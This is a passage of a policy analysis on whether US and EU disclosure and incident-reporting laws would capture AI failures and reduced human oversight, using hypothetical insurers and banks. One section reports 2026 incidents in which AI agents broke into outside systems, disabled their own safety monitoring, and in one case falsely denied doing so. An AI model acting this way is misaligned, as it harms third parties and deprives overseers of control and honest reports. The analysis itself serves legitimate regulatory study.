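The SEC's best-known cybersecurity lawsuit concerned SolarWinds, a software company. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates and used it to reach government agencies and other customers, an attack that became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and understated known risks. The events came before the 2023 rule, so the SEC relied on older laws against fraud and poor accounting controls.

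In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about how the company reported the cyberattack. The judge also held that a law requiring "internal accounting controls" does not cover cybersecurity controls. The SEC could still pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false. On November 20, 2025 it permanently dropped the rest of the case, saying the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

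If other courts interpret the accounting-controls law the same way, the SEC would also struggle to use it against a company with poor human oversight of AI. The anti-fraud rule would still cover false claims about human review, but the lawsuit gives little guidance on how wrong such a claim would have to be, because it ended without a trial on the website statement.

The SEC had more success with settlements. In October 2024, four companies affected by the same attack agreed to pay a total of about $7 million over their disclosures. The IT company Unisys agreed to pay the most, $4 million. It had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. Commissioners Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected, arguing that the SEC should treat companies hit by cyberattacks as crime victims.

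As of May 2026, the SEC had brought no case specifically over a late or inadequate report under Item 1.05, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Companies have so far been responding to the possibility of enforcement.

### The banking groups' case for repeal

Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. In April 2026 they repeated the request and asked it to repeal Item 106 as well. Their letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), cites Atkins's refusal to write special disclosure rules for AI as a reason to have none for cybersecurity.

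Their most serious objection is that publicity during an attack can help criminals. A disclosure may alert the attackers that the company has noticed them, and attract others while its defenses are weak. Criminals can also use the rule to extort victims by threatening to report them to the SEC. In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, a ransomware group reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink.

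The rule already addresses part of this danger. A company need not publish technical details that would hinder its response, and the four-day deadline starts only when it decides that the incident is material. The associations reply that the national-security exception is too narrow and requires a company to consult federal agencies while still dealing with the attack. That is a good argument for making delays easier to obtain, but a weaker one for abolishing the duty to report.

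They also argue that banks must already make confidential reports under at least ten federal requirements. These reports help the authorities coordinate a defense, but investors never see them. If public reporting ended, a bank's shareholders would lose information, even if its supervisors did not.

The associations see the growth of voluntary reports as proof that companies don't need a mandatory item. Since Gerding's statement, companies have made about 50 voluntary filings, while mandatory filings fell by more than half in 2025. But part of that shift happened because the staff advised companies to use the other item for immaterial incidents. Companies may also volunteer less if they no longer risk missing a mandatory deadline.

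Bell's thesis is the strongest reply to the case against Item 1.05, because it found faster disclosure and stronger price reactions even though other breach-notification laws already existed. The earlier research on hidden attacks also counts against that case, because those companies were subject to the general rules that the associations want to bring back.

Their case against Item 106 is stronger. They complain that companies now publish similar descriptions of committees and procedures, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that companies' disclosures tended to match those of their industry peers in length and detail. Uyeda has suggested simplifying the item to avoid possibly "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to the law firm BCLP. For people who want disclosure to improve security, that pressure is part of the purpose, but there is little evidence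 so far that the annual descriptions put pressure on companies through share prices.

Both cybersecurity items were still in force in early December 2026. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) said that the staff would turn to the regulation's other requirements after executive pay, so Item 106 could still change. The SEC proposed cuts to pay disclosure in November but does not appear to have proposed repealing either cybersecurity item.

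### The 2026 agent incidents under Item 1.05

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

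Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

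Neither company was filing regular reports with the SEC at the time. Suppose a company listed on a US stock exchange had developed these models instead. It would have had to file under Item 1.05 only if the event was material and met all three parts of the rule's definition of a cybersecurity incident:

- The event was unauthorized.
- It happened on the company's own information systems or through them. This includes systems that the company uses but does not own.
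- It endangered the confidentiality, integrity or availability of *the company's* systems or of the information in them.

The Medicare breach was unauthorized, since the agent had no right to enter the portal. If the agent was running on the developer's computers, the breach also took place through the developer's systems. But the endangered system belonged to the Australian government, so on a natural reading of the disclosure rules, the developer would not have had to file, however serious the breach.

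Item 1.05 would place the duty to disclose on the portal's owner, if the owner were a listed company that knew about the breach. If a listed US health insurer had run the portal and learned of the breach only in September, its reporting deadline would not have started during the summer. The developer might have known about the breach that summer, but the rule would not have required it to tell investors or the insurer.

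The same reasoning applies to the four test incidents, because the models endangered other organizations' systems. A misconfigured test might also have exposed the developer's own network to attack, which would meet the third part of the definition. The developer would then have had to decide whether the exposure was material. Without a large loss or a serious threat to its business, it could probably have decided it was not.

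Meta and Google have confirmed that their AI models entered other companies' systems, according to CNN (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are both listed companies, but neither would have had to file under Item 1.05 merely because its model entered another company's systems.

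Two other incidents at OpenAI come closer to the definition. In October the company said that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). One agent then falsely denied it. Both incidents happened on OpenAI's own systems and arguably endangered the integrity of those systems, but whether they were unauthorized depends on what the instructions allowed. Even if a listed company concluded that such incidents were unauthorized, it would have to file only if they were also material.

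Other rules could still apply to all of these events. A listed developer would risk a case like the one against Unisys if it described such breaches as merely hypothetical in its next annual report. It would also have to discuss them if they were likely to lead to costly lawsuits or new laws that would materially affect its business. But these general rules set no four-day deadline and leave much more to the company's judgment.

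### Costly mistakes by authorized systems

Many of the failures that human reviewers are meant to prevent are not security breaches. Suppose a faulty update makes the insurer's AI system overpay claims by $300 million, more than three years of profit. The loss is plainly material, but Item 1.05 does not apply because the insurer had authorized the system to make payments, nobody broke in, and its data remained safe.

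| Event at a listed company | Covered by the definition? |
|---|---|
| A hacker tricks its AI agent into sending out customer records | Yes |
| Its AI agent deletes a customer database it had no permission to change | Yes, since an accident can count as unauthorized |
| Its AI agent breaks into another organization's system | Probably not, unless its own systems are also at risk |
| Its authorized claims system overpays by $300 million | No |
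| Its authorized claims system wrongly refuses 5,000 claims | No |
| It dismisses the people who approved the system's payments | No |

Investors might not learn of the $300 million loss until the insurer's next quarterly report, as much as three months later. Under the SEC's proposal for half-yearly reporting, the wait could be about six months. Stock exchanges expect companies to publish important news quickly, but their rules leave more room for judgment than a fixed deadline would.

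They might never learn about the refused claims, which lower the insurer's costs. The insurer may have to disclose a resulting lawsuit or investigation, but only if someone notices the pattern.

The definition also favors companies that give their AI systems wide permissions, because removing human oversight could reduce the number of incidents they have to consider reporting. If an agent needs a person's approval for payments above $10,000 and finds a way to pay $50,000 without it, the payment is unauthorized and may count as an incident. If the company has removed the approval step, the same payment is authorized and cannot count.

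### Designing a rule for AI incidents

An incident item for AI would need to define an incident by the harm an AI system causes, whether or not the system had permission to act. It should also cover harm to other people's systems and money, and set a fixed dollar threshold like those Georgiev proposes. With a threshold of $10 million in losses to anyone, for example, the insurer would have to report both the overpayment and the 5,000 refused claims, which cost customers $20 million.

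A single fault can cause thousands of small errors, none of which is worth reporting alone. In 2022 the SEC proposed that companies add up immaterial cyber incidents when judging materiality, but it dropped this from the final rule. The rule's definition of an incident still covers a "series of related unauthorized occurrences", a phrase that the banking groups find unclear and want the SEC to delete. An AI rule could be more precise by treating all errors with the same cause, such as one faulty update, as one incident.

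Deadlines are harder to set. Under the cyber rule, the deadline runs from the company's own decision, and few filings give the date of that decision. An AI rule could require the company to state when the error began, when someone noticed it and when managers decided to report it. It could also require managers to decide within a fixed period, such as 30 days from discovery. But a deadline based on discovery gives a company a reason to misstate the discovery date. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, from HKU Business School, describes this risk for breach-notification laws. The company would therefore have to keep records that an auditor or regulator could check.

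To reveal anything about human oversight, the report would have to include a few facts that Item 1.05 does not require:

- whether a person had to approve the action, and whether someone did;
- whether a person, a customer or another AI system found the error, and how long that took;
- whether the company had reduced human review of that system in the past year.

Investors could use these answers to begin distinguishing failures that attentive reviewers missed from failures that occurred when nobody was reviewing. One report would be weak evidence, since even careful reviewers miss some errors, but a series of reports in which customers always found the errors first would be more worrying.

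The worry that disclosure helps attackers applies to only some AI incidents. Once a company has corrected a faulty update that made its claims system overpay, reporting the error gives criminals little to use. It is much more dangerous to report that a hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI agent send money before the company has fixed the weakness. For incidents like this, the rule could allow a short delay and let companies leave out the technical details.

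An AI disclosure rule would also need to separate urgent news from routine figures. If companies had to file Form 8-K for every AI error, investors would face the clutter that Atkins warns about, and companies might again report events that did little harm. Smaller errors and near misses belong in an annual table, along with the share of AI actions that people approved and the share of planted errors they caught. The weak response to Item 106 suggests that descriptions of committees would be a poor substitute for these figures, although researchers have not tested how investors would respond to them.

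An SEC filing alone would not protect people like the Medicare portal's users. The developer would also have to notify the owner of the system its agent entered, and that duty should apply to private companies too.

The hardest problem is that a company can report only the errors it finds. Hackers sometimes publicize their attacks, and banks notice when criminals use stolen cards, but wrongly refused insurance claims may never come to light. Managers who disclose mainly when they expect investors to find out anyway would have little reason to report such errors, and an insurer without human reviewers would find fewer of them. An AI disclosure rule would therefore have to require regular checks of a random sample of decisions, carried out by people independent of the managers whose costs the checks might raise.

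## What European law requires companies to report, and to whom

European Union law requires companies to report many kinds of failure quickly, but most of these reports go to authorities that keep them confidential. Investors see only what companies publish under two laws, one on news that could move a share price and one on sustainability.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Public? |
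|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 17 | Information likely to move the share price significantly | As soon as possible | Investors | Yes |
| Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) | Material effects on people, the environment or the company | Once a year | Investors and the public | Yes |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after discovery; two later reports | Financial supervisor | Only anonymous totals |
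| NIS2 Directive | A significant cyber incident in a sector such as energy, health or cloud computing | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Usually not |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | National market surveillance authority | Usually not |
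| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | Usually not |

None of these laws lists the removal of human oversight as a trigger for reporting. A hypothetical bank shows what they do cover. The bank is listed in the EU, employs 12,000 people, makes a pre-tax profit of €2 billion a year, and uses an AI agent to decide on consumer loans. In 2027 it dismisses the 300 loan officers who checked the agent's refusals, which saves €18 million a year, and leaves two managers watching a dashboard of approval rates. On Monday, March 6, 2028, it discovers that the agent has wrongly refused 8,000 applicants in six weeks, because an update made it misread the payslips of people who are paid weekly. The bank has lost €3.2 million in profit on loans it should have made, and the applicants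 will pay a total of €4.8 million more to borrow elsewhere.

### News that could move the share price

According to the law firm HSF Kramer, companies whose securities trade on EU markets must publish, as soon as possible, any inside information that directly concerns them. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to affect the share price significantly if published.

This goes further than US law, under which a company doesn't have to publish a fact merely because it is material. If the insurer from the earlier examples were listed in Paris and its claims system overpaid by €300 million, it would have to announce the loss promptly rather than wait for its next quarterly report. The duty also covers good news, so an insurer that raised its profit by an eighth by dismissing its adjusters might have to announce the saving. It could still argue that the added risk was too uncertain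 to count as precise information.

A company may delay an announcement if publishing immediately would harm its legitimate interests and if it can keep the matter confidential. From June 5, 2026, under the EU Listing Act, the information must also not contradict the company's latest public statement on the same subject. A bank that had told investors that people review every refusal could not delay announcing price-sensitive news that no one was reviewing them.

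Under another change in the Listing Act, companies no longer have to announce the intermediate steps of a "protracted process", one that unfolds in stages, such as a merger. They must publish the final event, or disclose the matter earlier if they can no longer ensure confidentiality, as Arthur Cox (2026) explains. Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* describes the list of final events that the EU published on July 16. The list is not exhaustive, and Jones Day (2026) points out that companies must still judge other cases themselves and be able to justify their silence to the authorities.

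If a supervisor spent 18 months investigating how a bank's AI agent treats applicants, the bank might therefore have to announce only the outcome. A company has less room to delay announcing a sudden loss, because the loss has already happened when the company discovers it.

The bank in the example would probably announce nothing, because neither the lost profit (0.16% of its annual profit) nor the saving from dismissing the loan officers (0.9%) is likely to move its share price.

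### Double materiality

The CSRD uses a broader test. According to Linklaters (2026), it now covers EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The Omnibus I Directive set these thresholds, removing many smaller companies from the law's scope. EU countries have until March 19, 2027 to write the changes into national law.

Companies follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the European Commission adopts from drafts by EFRAG, an advisory body. XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that a shortened version entered into force on November 10, 2026. It applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2027, and companies already subject to the directive may use it a year early.

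The general standard, EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), sets out the principle of double materiality. A company must report in two cases:

- Financial materiality: the matter affects, or could reasonably be expected to affect, the company's financial results, cash flows or access to finance.
- Impact materiality: the company has a material effect on people or the environment, whether or not this affects its finances.

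The second case partly addresses the complaint that securities law ignores losses borne by other people. The 8,000 refusals hardly affect the bank's profit, but they could be material because of their effect on the applicants. The standard also counts the decisions of trade unions and civil society groups, not just those of investors and lenders.

But sustainability statements, like incident reports, can include only the harm a company finds. Under the standard, companies report information available without undue cost or effort, and they need not search exhaustively. If the bank had never found its error, its statement could have omitted the refusals.

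The effort to cut paperwork also limits what companies must report. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772*, explains that EFRAG's draft removed 61% of the mandatory datapoints. EFRAG estimated that this would save companies €3.7 billion from 2027 to 2031, and found the effect on readers too hard to quantify. The Commission then added a right from the Omnibus directive to omit information that could seriously harm a company's commercial position. A bank might argue that this right covers its AI agent's error rate.

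Double materiality also doesn't make shareholders pay for the applicants' €4.8 million loss, so the disclosure matters to shareholders only if customers, courts or regulators respond to it.

### What the workforce and consumer standards could reveal

Under EFRAG's *ESRS S1* (2026), the standard on a company's own workforce, companies report their number of employees by country and type of contract, and the turnover of permanent staff. These figures make large job cuts easy to see. The bank's headcount would fall from 12,000 to 11,700, and the dismissals would add about 2.5 percentage points to its turnover rate.

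As with revenue per employee, neither figure would show whether the people who left had checked refusals, or whether those who stayed had time to check them. The turnover rate also combines dismissals with resignations, retirements and deaths.

Companies must also report how many non-employees, such as agency staff, they rely on if these workers are connected to material effects or risks. But people who work for a supplier, such as an outsourcing firm that checks refusals for the bank, fall under a separate standard.

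The consumer standard, EFRAG's *ESRS S4* (2026), comes closer to the subject because it covers discrimination and access to products and services. A company must describe how it prevents and repairs material harm to consumers, how it checks that its efforts work, and how customers can complain. It must also explain how it handles conflicts between those efforts and "other business pressures". For the bank, that could mean explaining why it saved €18 million a year on checking, although it may well offer only a vague sentence about balancing efficiency and fairness.

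Companies have to report a human rights incident only if a court, an administrative authority or the OECD, an intergovernmental body that promotes standards for multinational companies, has formally found that it occurred. The Commission tightened this wording before adopting the standards, and also deleted a reference to proceedings that had only been started. The 8,000 wrongful refusals that the bank itself discovered would therefore not count as a human rights incident, even if they were discriminatory, until one of these bodies confirmed them, perhaps years later. The bank might still have to describe the harm in general terms as a material effect on consumers.

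The best legal basis for reporting automation levels is a more general clause, which requires a company to add its own disclosures if the standards do not cover a material effect in enough detail. The company must use figures it can verify and consider how comparable they are with those of other companies in its sector. A bank whose AI agent decides on most loans could reasonably conclude that it should publish the share of refusals that a person reviewed. But each bank decides this for itself, and two banks could choose figures that are not comparable. Standards for particular industries might have solved this, but DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* notes that the Omnibus removed them.

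The information would also arrive late. The bank's statement for 2028 would appear in 2029, about a year after it discovered the error.

### Technology failures at financial firms

DORA has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account of its reporting rules. The report comes from the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets.

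An incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms either the firm's data or the services it provides. "Security" includes the accuracy and availability of data, so an incident does not have to involve a hacker. An incident is major if it has a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. Detailed rules set thresholds for this, such as lasting more than 24 hours or costing more than €100,000, and an incident normally has to cross at least two of them.

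The misread payslips would probably qualify. The update corrupted the data the agent relied on, the problem lasted six weeks, and the lost profit of €3.2 million counts as a cost. If the bank discovered the error at 9 a.m. on March 6 and classified it as major at 3 p.m., it would have to:

1. send its supervisor an initial notification by 7 p.m. that day;
2. send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notification, so by 7 p.m. on Thursday, March 9;
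3. send a final report on the causes, the remedy and the costs within a month of the second report, so by April 9 at the latest.

DORA requires reports much sooner than the SEC's cyber rule does and covers accidental failures that the US rule might not, but investors do not receive the reports. However, a firm must promptly tell clients about a major incident that affects the clients' financial interests. A letter to thousands of people rarely stays secret, so investors could learn of the bank's error that way.

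The definition fits poor judgment less well. If the agent read every payslip correctly but was bad at predicting who would repay, it would be working as the bank had built it, with accurate data and no interruption. Probably nothing would have compromised the security of the bank's systems. The 8,000 applicants would suffer the same harm, but the supervisor might receive no report under DORA.

### NIS2 and the single reporting point

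NIS2 imposes similar duties on companies in other important sectors. Its definition of a significant incident includes considerable damage to other people, which the SEC's rule does not cover. Banks report under DORA instead because that law is more specific. NIS2 could still apply to the cloud company that runs the bank's agent if the fault began there and disrupted the service.

A company may have to report one incident under several laws, to different authorities and on different forms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting cyber and data incidents, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, but this is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package. The package includes a new approach to reporting these incidents, according to The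 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament must also agree. A split in its largest political group had paused the Parliament's talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

A shared form would save companies work during an emergency, but it would not by itself give investors anything to read.

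### The duty to provide human oversight

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, in addition to reporting. Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer (the company that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own lending agent must meet both sets of duties.

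The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, setting prices for life and health insurance, and choosing whom to hire. It doesn't include deciding car damage claims, so the insurer in the earlier examples could dismiss its adjusters without breaching these articles. The entry on credit also doesn't cover systems that assess loans to companies. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

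These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the law postponed the rules for listed uses, including credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices are delayed by 12 months, to August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amended Act, states that the new law did not roll back anything already in force.

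Even when the articles apply, they leave companies a lot of discretion. They do not require a person to approve each decision, limit how many cases one reviewer may handle, or specify how many errors reviewers should catch. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own staff.

The bank's agent made about 50,000 decisions in the six weeks before the bank discovered the error. If the two managers had reviewed every decision, they would have had about 35 seconds for each. Instead, they watched totals on a dashboard, where a rise in refusals among weekly-paid workers was easy to miss. They had the authority to stop the agent and may have had the training. The Act does not mention time, though a regulator could argue that "support" includes it. A court might decide that two people cannot effectively oversee such a system, but the bank's lawyers could make a respectable case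 that they can.

Investors may learn a little from these rules. Providers will have to enter most high-risk systems in a public EU database, along with instructions for use that describe the oversight measures. A shareholder could use the database to see how people are supposed to oversee the bank's agent, but not how many people do so or what problems they catch.

EU data protection law generally lets people demand human intervention when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by machine. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a similar right when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. These rights are a weak substitute for routine human checks because applicants have to ask. Still, if only 5% of the 8,000 applicants asked, the bank would have to review 400 refusals, and a careful reviewer would probably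 notice what they had in common.

### Serious AI incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, reporting for lending agents very likely also starts in December 2027.

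A lending error can meet this definition only if it violates fundamental rights. If the bank's agent had marked down applicants with foreign-sounding names, it would probably have broken EU law against ethnic discrimination, and the bank would have to report by March 21, 15 days after it learned of the problem. The misread payslips are a harder case because being paid weekly is not a protected characteristic, although a regulator could argue that the bank breached data protection law by using inaccurate personal data. If the agent only misjudged who would repay, the refusals might not count as a serious incident, however many people they affected.

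If the bank had bought the agent from a supplier, the supplier would be the provider, and the bank would have to tell both the supplier and the authority about a serious incident immediately. The US cyber rule requires no such warning between companies. This article does not require anyone to inform the refused applicants.

Article 55 covers a small group of developers whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

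Article 55 suits the agent incidents of 2026 better than the SEC's Item 1.05 because it covers harm to others. If an agent broke into a European hospital's patient records, its developer would probably have to tell the AI Office, even if the developer's own systems were never in danger. The duty also applies to privately held developers. But a listed developer would have to tell its shareholders only if the breach was also serious enough to move the share price.

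### What the first year of DORA reports contains

DORA is the only one of these incident regimes for which the authorities have published detailed figures relevant to the bank. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm subject to the law. More than 60% were at banks, which averaged 0.57 each. The ESAs counted only incidents for which they had a final report by February 5, 2026. That excluded about 15% of those notified, so firms probably notified close to 4,000.

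| Finding | Share of major incidents |
|---|---|
| System failure as the type of incident | 51% |
| Failure at an outside supplier or other third party | 29% |
| Human error among the causes | 12% |
| Cybersecurity incident | 10% |
| Effects in more than one country | about a third |
| No clients affected, or fewer than 1,000 | almost 60% |

A rule limited to cyberattacks would therefore miss most of these incidents. The figures are less informative about AI, because firms choose among five broad causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. A mistake by an AI agent could appear under at least two of these, and the published totals do not separate such mistakes from faults like a broken server.

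The totals also count some events many times. When the eurozone's main payment system failed for about ten hours in February 2025, every firm for which the incident was major had to file its own report. A power cut in Spain and Portugal produced another peak in April. The ESAs warn that the number of incidents does not by itself indicate risk. Banks had been reporting major payment incidents since 2018, so they may be better at reporting than firms in other sectors.

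The financial details are poor. Almost 40% of the reports reported no costs, about 10% gave costs below €1,000, and another 15% left the field empty. The ESAs suspect that some firms wrongly left out the working time of their own staff. A few firms entered dates instead of amounts in the field for money recovered. This was the first year, and automatic checks should improve the data, but an investor could not have used these figures to estimate the cost of a typical failure.

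### Whether confidential reports can affect a bank's value

Investors cannot react to reports they never see, and the published averages don't help much because they don't show how banks differ. Suppose one bank had no major incidents last year and another had five. Investors who know only the average of 0.57 have no reason to pay more for the first bank's shares than for the second's, so neither bank's owners gain from preventing incidents until the costs of incidents show up in the accounts.

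Confidential reports can still affect a company's value because supervisors can act on them. A bank supervisor can require a bank with weak controls to fund itself with more capital. Suppose the bank in the example has €80 billion of risk-weighted assets, the measure on which capital requirements are based. If its supervisor raises its requirement by 0.25 percentage points, the bank needs €200 million more capital. If shareholders expect a 10% return on that money and lenders would have accepted 4%, the extra cost is €12 million a year, which cancels two-thirds of the saving from dismissing the loan officers.

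The European Central Bank publishes the capital requirements of the large banks it supervises, so investors would see the increase, but they might not learn that it was connected to the lending agent. They could still value the bank correctly, because the higher cost of capital lowers its profits whatever the reason. A supervisor would probably not impose such an increase over one lending error of €3.2 million. It might after several reports that pointed to the same lack of checking, a pattern outsiders could not have noticed.

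The reports may also make it riskier for a company to stay silent. A bank that has told its supervisor in writing that an incident was major cannot later claim that its managers did not know about it. It may still conclude that the incident was not price-sensitive, because the tests for "major" and "price-sensitive" differ, but it will have to defend that conclusion if the share price falls when the news comes out.

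Outsiders can't easily measure any of this, because an event study needs a date and the reports are confidential. Researchers with access to the reports could compare banks' share prices and borrowing costs after incidents that became public with those after incidents that stayed confidential. They could also check whether banks with repeated incidents later faced higher capital requirements, which would show how much supervisors already raise the cost of weak oversight.

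Publishing each firm's number of incidents would help investors tell firms apart, but evidence from the first year suggests it could also mislead them. A bank that looks hard for errors reports more of them, and one that shares its systems with a dozen others reports failures it did not cause. A fairer figure would show how the firm found its errors. If the bank had to publish the share of wrongful refusals that its own reviewers caught before a customer complained, dismissing 300 of them would have made the figure worse.

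## Whether reporting safety and automation figures changes conduct

Since 2010, US mining companies have had to include their safety records in SEC filings, and injuries at their mines fell. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often automated driving ended unexpectedly, but it dropped the requirement in 2026 because the figures were of little use for judging safety.

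### Mine safety records in SEC filings

The Dodd-Frank Act requires companies that operate mines and report to the SEC to disclose in their periodic reports certain safety violations, related penalties and legal actions, and deaths, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). They must also file Form 8-K when they receive certain orders from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine regulator, such as an imminent danger order, which signals an especially serious breach. Congress imposed these requirements after several underground coal mine disasters, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

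MSHA already published the same records on its website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could test what happens when public information also appears in financial reports. The study compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9% relative to the comparison mines.

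Citations fell by about as much as injuries. Mines report their own injuries but inspectors issue the citations, so underreporting probably does not explain the whole improvement. The study measured citations per hour of inspection, so their fall does not just reflect fewer inspections. A more serious concern is that MSHA stepped up enforcement after the same disasters. If MSHA or the press put more pressure on listed companies than on others, that pressure may explain some of the improvement.

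Investors reacted to the filings even though the facts were already public. According to Chicago Booth, the median share-price reaction to a safety citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company also reported it on Form 8-K than when it appeared only on MSHA's website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value around filings about these orders. The size of the reaction is therefore uncertain.

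The filings may also have affected managers directly, because a chief executive who must certify a report listing every mine's violations has a reason to ask about them. If so, a similar rule for AI could change what managers do even if investors paid little attention.

The safety improvement seems to have come with a fairly small loss of productivity by the industry's standards. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, productivity at other mines in the same state was down 11% and accident rates were down 18 to 80%. For each 1% of lost productivity, accidents fell by roughly 2 to 7%, compared with about 14% fewer injuries under the disclosure rule. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different mines and measure safety differently.

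Karen Woody, a legal commentator, argues in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that using securities law for social ends stretches the concept of materiality "to a breaking point". She also objects that the rule misses mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. The share-price reactions partly answer the first objection, since some investors evidently cared. The second is harder to answer, and it applies equally to private companies that use AI.

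The rule does not require a mine operator to disclose citations that MSHA issues to independent contractors, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Final Rule*. An operator could therefore improve its published record by giving contractors the most dangerous work. Presto's "non-intervention" rate similarly left out its remote workers.

The mining rule had an advantage that a rule for AI would lack, because government inspectors were already visiting mines and recording violations. MSHA also offers an online tool that calculates each mine's serious citations per 100 inspection hours. The SEC only had to put existing figures where investors would see them, whereas for most AI systems nobody outside the company counts the errors.

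### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement occurs when a self-driving car leaves automated mode because the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. California required companies to report disengagements every year. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the reports gave the date, location and cause of each disengagement, along with the miles each car had driven. Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles in the two years to November 2019, with about one disengagement per 10,000 miles.

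A company could lower the rate at which its test drivers take over by improving its software or by telling the drivers to wait longer. Suppose two companies test the same software for a million miles each, and each meets 400 situations in which a careful driver would have doubts. If no driver took over, the software would handle 390 of each company's situations and crash in the other ten.

| | Drivers take over when in doubt | Drivers wait as long as they dare |
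|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 400 | 50 |
| Disengagements per 10,000 miles | 4 | 0.5 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |

The drivers who wait prevent eight of the ten crashes but react too late to prevent the other two. Their company's tests are more dangerous, yet its published rate looks eight times better.

It is unclear how often companies gave their drivers such instructions. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites research finding that disengagements started by the system became less common, while the rate of those started by drivers remained high. This suggests that drivers across the industry kept intervening, although some companies may have discouraged it.

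The rates were not comparable between companies either. The requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform reports, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the reports did not record the type of road, and that a company testing a new component would probably have a different rate from one testing a finished system. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

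The mix of roads alone can reverse a ranking of companies by disengagement rate. Suppose one company has 2 disengagements per 10,000 miles in cities and 0.1 on highways, while its rival has 3 and 0.2. The first company has the lower rate on both, but if it does 80% of its driving in cities and the rival only 20%, its overall rate is 1.62 and the rival's is 0.76.

California never intended the reports as a ranking. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses them as an example of a wider problem, in which people treat monitoring data as if it were designed to compare systems.

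### What California reports now

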